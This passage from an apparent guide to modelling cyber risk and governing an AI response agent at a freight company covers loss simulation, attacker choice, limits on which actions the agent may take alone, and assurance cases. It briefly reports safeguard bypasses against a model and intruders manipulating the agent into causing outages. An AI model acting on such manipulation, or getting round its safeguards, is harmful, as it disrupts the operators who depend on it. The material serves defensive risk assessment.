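Averages can also hide sudden jumps. AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the leap in hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes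 with Z.ai, but their finding on timing is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's.

Some parts of a threat model expire much faster than others. Thieves will probably want the freight company's customer contracts for years, but an assumption about which software flaws they can exploit may last only until the next fix appears. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The company should review its entries for attempts and cost at least every six months, and its entry for access whenever the system map changes.

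## Combining the results and deciding on deployment

The freight company now has miss rates for its detectors, error rates for its analyst, a count of needless isolations and the results of attacks on the whole system. Its owners want to know what these amount to in pounds a year, and whether to let the response agent switch off machines without asking anyone.

### Simulating losses with FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates losses from three factors: how often attackers try, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of each success. FAIR's name for the chance of success is "vulnerability", so in this method the word means a probability and not a weakness in a machine. On average,

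annual loss = attempts × chance of success × cost of each success.

The assessor assigns probabilities to a range of values for each factor, and a computer simulates thousands of years. For each year, it draws a number of attempts, determines which succeed, draws a cost for each success and adds up the costs. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how costly the worst years could be as well as the average cost. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIR as the most mature attempt to apply the kind of calculation insurers use to cyber risk.

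Suppose the company expects 12 serious attempts a year from intruders skilled enough to steal the contracts, and each success costs £1 million. (These figures are new and invented.) The company has three estimates of the chance that an attempt succeeds. Its detectors miss 10% and 20% of attempts, and multiplying those rates gives 2%. When both detectors ran on the same attacks, 8% of the attacks got past both, which matches the joint-miss formula for a correlation of 0.5. When testers adapted their attacks to the assembled system, they reached the contracts in 20% of attempts.

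The tests of the response agent reveal another loss. Suppose intruders trick the agent into cutting off the dispatch system four times a year, at £100,000 an outage.

| Basis for the success rate | Rate | Expected loss from theft | With outages | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the miss rates | 2% | £0.24 million | £0.64 million | 21% |
| Both detectors on the same attacks | 8% | £0.96 million | £1.36 million | 62% |
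| Attacking the assembled system | 20% | £2.4 million | £2.8 million | 91% |

The last column assumes that attempts arrive at random. The expected loss from theft varies tenfold with the success rate alone, so refining the rest of the simulation would be a poor use of time until the company has settled on a rate.

The company should discard the 2%, because its own test showed that the detectors' misses are correlated. The 8% suits intruders who don't study the defence, and the 20% suits those who do. If half the serious attempts come from each kind, the expected loss from theft is

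12 × (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.20) × £1 million = £1.68 million.

The 20% is also uncertain. If it came from 10 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 34%, which corresponds to a loss of £1.2 million to £4 million. If the number of attempts could also range from 6 to 24, the loss could be as low as £0.6 million or as high as about £8 million, though both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

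### How the inputs change the ranking of options

A range this wide can still be enough to make some decisions. Suppose the company has £200,000 a year to spend on one of two improvements. A new network detector would halve the intruders' success rate. An approval step, requiring a person to agree before the agent isolates the dispatch system, would prevent all four outages. Assume for now that asking for approval doesn't slow the response enough to matter.

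| Success rate | Saving from the detector | Saving from approval | Attempts a year at which the savings are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £0.12 million | £0.4 million | 40 |
| 8% | £0.48 million | £0.4 million | 10 |
| 20% | £1.2 million | £0.4 million | 4 |

An assessor who multiplied the miss rates would recommend the approval step and reject the detector, which would save less than it costs. If the combined miss rate is 8% or 20%, the detector comes first. At 8%, however, 6 attempts a year instead of 12 would cut the detector's saving to £0.24 million and put the approval step first again. The ranking also depends on the number of outages, which could rise if intruders told one another how to cause them.

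With 12 attempts a year, the company only needs to know whether the success rate is above about 7% to choose between these two options. The test's whole confidence interval is above that, so the company doesn't need a more precise estimate.

### Adding the attacker's choice

FAIR treats the 12 attempts as fixed, but a better defence may cause some intruders to go elsewhere. Adversarial risk analysis, which predicts the choices of an attacker whose aims are uncertain, can estimate how many intruders would still target the company.

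Suppose 16 capable intruders each year consider the freight company and one rival. An attack on either costs the intruder £5,000 and succeeds 20% of the time. The rival's data are worth £100,000 to an intruder, so attacking the rival brings an average profit of

0.20 × £100,000 − £5,000 = £15,000.

The freight company thinks its contracts are worth between nothing and £400,000 to any given intruder, with every value equally likely. An intruder prefers the freight company if the contracts are worth more than £100,000 to them, which is true of 75% of intruders, or 12 of the 16.

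If the company halves intruders' success rate to 10%, the contracts have to be worth more than £200,000 to attract an intruder. Only half the intruders then choose the company, so it faces 8 attempts and expects 0.8 successes. FAIR with a fixed frequency would have predicted 1.2, because it would have kept the number of attempts at 12. The extra benefit comes from being a harder target than the rival. If the rival buys the same detector, the profit from attacking the rival falls to £5,000, the threshold returns to £100,000 and the company again faces 12 attempts.

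Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, combine this kind of reasoning with a simulation of how an attack spreads. Their method has six steps:

1. Divide the system into blocks and draw the links along which an attack could pass.
2. Estimate the chance that an attack tries to enter at each block, or at several together.
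3. Estimate the chance that each block's protection fails, against an outsider and against an attack arriving from a neighbouring block.
4. Simulate where each attack gets to and what it costs.
5. For attackers who choose their targets, simulate the choice as well.
6. Repeat this for each set of defences the owner could afford, and pick the best.

The second step can require many figures, since ten entry points have 1,023 possible combinations. Camacho and colleagues suggest simplifying it by assuming that an attack hits every entry point at once with some probability, and otherwise hits just one, with each equally likely. In the fourth step, the model adds up the costs of damaged equipment across blocks, but for downtime it counts only the longest stoppage, since the blocks are out of action at the same time.

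For learned components, the third step uses a security evaluation curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the strength of an attack. In one example, an image classifier under a fairly weak attack is right about 87% of the time with no defence and 93% with any of three defences, so its chance of failure is about 13% without a defence and 7% with one. But each curve covers only one method of attack. A company that took its figures from a curve for a simple attack could underestimate the chance of failure against an adaptive adversary, which is the mistake adaptive testing is meant to prevent.

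The third step can represent co-failure if the assessor fills it in carefully. At the freight company, 10% of all attempts get past the file detector, and 8% get past both that and the network detector. The network detector therefore misses 80% of the attempts that get past the file detector, and the link between the two should use this figure rather than the 20% of all attempts that the network detector misses.

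In the fifth step, the attacker's expected utility from an attack is

p × u(success) + (1 − p) × u(failure),

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of success and u is how much the attacker values each outcome. The computer draws p and u from the defender's ranges, finds the attack with the highest expected utility, and repeats this many times. If the attacker chooses the company in 30% of the draws, the model uses 30% as the probability of being the target. It assumes that attackers know which defences are in place and always choose what looks best to them.

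### The self-driving fleet

Camacho and colleagues apply the method to a simplified version of a real case, a company that rents out self-driving cars. The system has three blocks. Attackers can reach the perception system, which senses other cars and obstacles, and the location system. They can reach the decision system, which sets speed and direction, through either one.

Two threats are untargeted: attacks that lock users out of their cars, and bad software or hardware updates. Two more come from attackers who choose their targets. A criminal gang wants data to sell and can deceive the cars' learned components, for instance by altering road signs. A terrorist group wants publicity and can do the same or jam the wireless signals. Either attacker could target one of two rival rental companies instead.

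The owner can buy a firewall, a module that makes the learned components harder to deceive, and a package of patching, intrusion detection and vulnerability scanning. The law requires insurance against equipment damage, and a dearer policy also covers downtime. That gives 16 combinations, of which 12 fit the rules and the budget of €3,400. The computer simulated each one 10,000 times, which took about ten minutes in all on an ordinary laptop. These were the best three:

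| Defences | Expected loss | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic insurance, anti-deception module, patching package | €22,835 | €2,300 | €25,135 |
| Full insurance, anti-deception module, firewall | €43,919 | €2,950 | €46,869 |
| Basic insurance, anti-deception module, firewall | €48,186 | €1,800 | €49,986 |

With only the basic insurance, the owner would lose more than €1.32 million in the worst 5% of years, averaging about €1.5 million. With the best combination, these figures fall to €59,520 and €72,756, and the chance of a year with no loss rises from zero to 17.4%.

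A 95% reduction for €2,300 is a surprisingly good bargain, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how effective each defence is. Camacho and colleagues describe a sensitivity test that varies the owner's aversion to risk. The best combination stays the same throughout, and the other two swap places when the owner is very averse to risk. That is reassuring about the owner's preferences, but it does not test whether the anti-deception module works as well as assumed. The recommendation to buy the module is probably the firmest part of the result, since all three combinations include it.

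The model also treats an attack on a rival as no loss to the owner. That is right for the owner, but a regulator responsible for all three companies couldn't count moving an attack from one company to another as an improvement.

### The dispute over putting figures on risk

Many assessors would say that none of this is worth the trouble. Drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues found serious problems with risk models for advanced AI, and several of those problems apply to the freight company. Most models rely on the assumption that their inputs are independent, which is "rarely justified". Modelling the dependence properly soon becomes unmanageable, because the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

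A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, can represent some of this dependence. However, its arrows can't form a loop, and the freight company's retraining is a loop, so the assessor would have to draw a separate copy of the system for each month.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that when attackers learn from their failures, a model that treats their attempts as independent and alike will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

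Assuming independence can also make bad years look too rare. With 12 attempts a year on average and a 20% success rate, about 10% of years have five or more thefts. Suppose the company can't tell whether the true rate is 5% or 35%, and considers them equally likely. The expected loss is still £2.4 million, but the chance of five or more thefts rises to about 21%. A simulation should therefore draw the rate once per simulated year. If it drew a new rate for every attempt, high and low draws would cancel out within each year and the result would still be 10%.

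The company also cannot check the model against experience for a long time. One theft in a year would be only 1.7 times as likely under a success rate of 8% as under 20%. Expert judgement can fill some gaps, and Touzet and colleagues recommend formal procedures, varied panels and training in how to estimate probabilities. Some researchers have tried using language models as the experts. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, and it clearly would be if the freight company asked a language model how often its language-model analyst makes mistakes.

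The argument for using figures anyway is that the company has to make a choice with or without them. If it buys the approval step before the detector, it is acting as though intruders succeed less than 7% of the time, even if nobody has written that down. Writing the figure down lets people dispute it. Touzet and colleagues add that figures show which step in an attack is most worth blocking and which uncertainty is most worth reducing, but they warn that people tend to trust a number more than its basis deserves.

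Camacho and colleagues admit that their method requires intensive modelling, but they prefer it to the coloured risk matrices that many organisations use. If a matrix rated theft as "likely" and "severe", the freight company still wouldn't know whether to buy the detector or the approval step.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using several imperfect models and checking whether they rank the options in the same order, even if their totals differ. This works for the freight company. Its totals at 8% and 20% are far apart, but the ranking is the same. The 2% model ranks the options differently because of an assumption that the company has already tested and rejected.

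The figures are weaker evidence that a risk is below some limit, because a model covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so its total will often be too low. The owners could reasonably use the £2.8 million figure to decide what to buy, but they shouldn't promise an insurer that losses will stay under £3 million.

### Which actions the agent may take alone

Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 experts for *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a report on moving such agents from the laboratory into use, written for CSET and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for a person at every step, but that stopping a service or wiping a computer is risky. They suggest setting the agent's authority separately for each kind of action, according to how complex the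 action is and how much harm a mistake would do. They note that human defenders rarely have complete freedom to act either.

The NCSC's September 2026 account is more cautious. As Martin reports, Chismon argues that attackers can clearly tell when an exploit works, whereas defenders often can't tell whether an action has succeeded. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it. The NCSC proposes judging the risk of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

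The freight company might apply those ideas like this:

| Action | Effect of a mistake | How to undo it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | Staff can't reach one website | The block expires | Agent |
| Isolate a laptop | One person can't work | Reconnect it | Agent, up to ten at once |
| Isolate the contracts server | Sales staff lose access | Reconnect it | Agent for 15 minutes, then a person |
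| Isolate the dispatch system | The lorries stop | Reconnect it, but deliveries are still late | A person |
| Restore a machine from a clean copy | Staff lose recent work, and investigators lose evidence | Usually impossible | A person |

An action can be technically reversible even when its consequences are not, as with the dispatch system. The company should also consider how predictably the agent behaved in the tests. If its choices changed a lot when testers renumbered the laptops, the company should give it less authority over all the laptops.

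The 15-minute rule lets the agent act at once and makes a person responsible for anything longer. If it works on the contracts server, the company might try it on the dispatch system. If an eight-hour outage costs £100,000 and the cost builds up evenly, a 15-minute outage would cost about £3,000. An intruder could trigger these short outages repeatedly, so the company would also need to limit how many the agent can cause in one night.

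The earlier comparison left out the losses caused by waiting for approval. The approval step saves £400,000 in outages and costs £200,000 to run, a net gain of £200,000. With 12 attempts a year, each percentage point that the delay adds to the intruders' success rate costs £120,000, so the step is worth having only if the delay adds less than about 1.7 points. If attempts doubled to 24 a year, the limit would fall to about 0.8 points. More frequent attacks therefore strengthen the case for letting the agent act alone.

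Some attacks are slow enough for a person to approve the response. Lohn and colleagues observe that large transfers take time and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. Copying three gigabytes of contracts over a 10-megabit-per-second connection takes 40 minutes, long enough to contact the duty manager. In Canale's simulation, the defence contained nearly twice as many attacks when a person reviewed every alert, even though the median delay more than tripled. By contrast, *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* describes systems that choose a defensive action within milliseconds. Nobody can approve those actions one at a time, so people can control them only by setting limits in advance.

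Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. This is sensible when the text comes from a trusted source and the summary doesn't trigger any automatic action. Summaries of logs are riskier, because attackers can corrupt them, as in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

### Fallback controls, guidance and law

The freight company needs a way to stop the agent if it misbehaves. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, to keep logs, and to be able to trace each action to a particular system or user. If the agent has isolated ten laptops and a server when it is stopped, they will stay isolated until somebody reconnects them, and an intruder may still be active. The plan should therefore name who reconnects the machines and who takes over the defence.

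Instructions to a language model are a weak fallback. DIGIT reports that the NCSC advises stating which actions an agent may take and when it should ask for approval, but combining these instructions with technical controls. During a long task, the model may lose an important instruction when software condenses its earlier context to save space.

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries have issued joint guidance, "Careful adoption of agentic AI services". According to the NCSC summary reprinted by New Business, organisations should start small, use agents only for low-risk tasks and apply established security controls from the outset. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* adds that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, quotes the guidance's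 test for deployment, which is whether the organisation can understand, monitor and contain what the agent does. A limit of ten laptops helps with containment, but the company would still need the logs and the tests to understand what the agent does.

In the United States, NIST is applying its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI in a Cyber AI Profile. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The freight company would need all three parts, since its defences are AI systems that an attacker can target. The profile describes target outcomes and leaves each organisation to decide how much loss it will tolerate.

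The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, but a recital in the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A response agent at a power company may therefore fall outside the high-risk requirements even if its mistakes could cut off important equipment. Camacho and colleagues suggest that risk calculations could help place a system in one of the Act's four tiers, but the high-risk tier depends mainly on what a system is for, so a large expected loss wouldn't be enough to qualify. The requirements are still a useful checklist for a company they don't cover. They include resistance to poisoned data and deceptive inputs, and precautions against biased outputs feeding back into later learning.

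### The assurance argument

A loss estimate alone doesn't justify signing off a deployment. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular claim about a system is true. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for the US Department of Defense in which developers agree the claims and the standard of evidence, test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case, and then keep the case up to date. The overall claim is that the system will do its job, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk.

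The main reason to cover safety and security in a single argument is that separate reviews can each pass an unsafe system. Penetration testers may look only for familiar software flaws in a robot, while a safety board checks that its machinery is reliable. Neither group examines whether a deceptive input could make the robot move dangerously.

The freight company would do best to start with a narrow claim, for example that the agent may isolate up to ten laptops without approval. Suppose each wrong isolation costs £200.

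| What the company has to show | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed the limit, whatever the models do | Tests of the limiting program alone | Any change to that program |
| Wrong isolations cost less than £25,000 a year | Several weeks in which the agent proposes actions and staff check them | More than two wrong isolations a week |
| The agent stops intruders whom staff alone would miss | Adaptive attacks on the assembled system, with and without the agent | Retraining, or a new model behind the analyst |
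| Staff can stop the agent and reconnect the laptops within ten minutes | An unannounced drill at night | A failed drill |

The company can establish the first and last rows while the intruders' success rate is still in dispute, because neither row depends on whether it is 8% or 20%. A claim that the agent may isolate any machine would depend heavily on that rate. Touzet et al. and Jackson et al. both stress that an assurance case doesn't replace a risk model, because the case isn't meant to cover every loss or estimate its likelihood. The model's results belong in the case as evidence.

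### Checking someone else's risk characterisation

A reader who has to judge a finished assessment, from a supplier or a consultant, can work through these questions:

1. **What system does it cover?** It should name the version of every model, along with the scripts, data and people that connect them.
2. **Which losses does it count?** Look for outages that the defence causes by itself and outages that attackers provoke, as well as intrusions.
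3. **Who is the attacker?** The threat model should state the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, attempts and cost, and who moves first.
4. **Did anyone attack the assembled system?** If not, find the place where the assessor multiplied miss rates, and ask for the joint miss rate.
5. **How hard did the testers try?** A success rate needs a budget and a method beside it. An exploitability figure needs a list of the attacks that the search could have found.
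6. **How many trials produced each rate?** "No successes in 10 attempts" is compatible with a true rate of 25%.
7. **Where does the attack frequency come from?** Ask what happens to it if the company changes its defences, or if its rivals do.
8. **Which figures did nobody measure?** Guesses are acceptable if the assessor labels them and gives a range.
9. **Does the recommendation survive?** Move each uncertain input to both ends of its range and see whether the options change places.
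10. **How bad is a bad year?** Ask whether the simulation drew uncertain rates once a year or afresh for each attack.
11. **What can the system do without asking?** For each action, the assessment should give the cost of a mistake, the way to undo it and the name of whoever answers for it.
12. **When does the assessment expire?** It should have a date and a list of reassessment triggers, and somebody other than the supplier should be watching for them.
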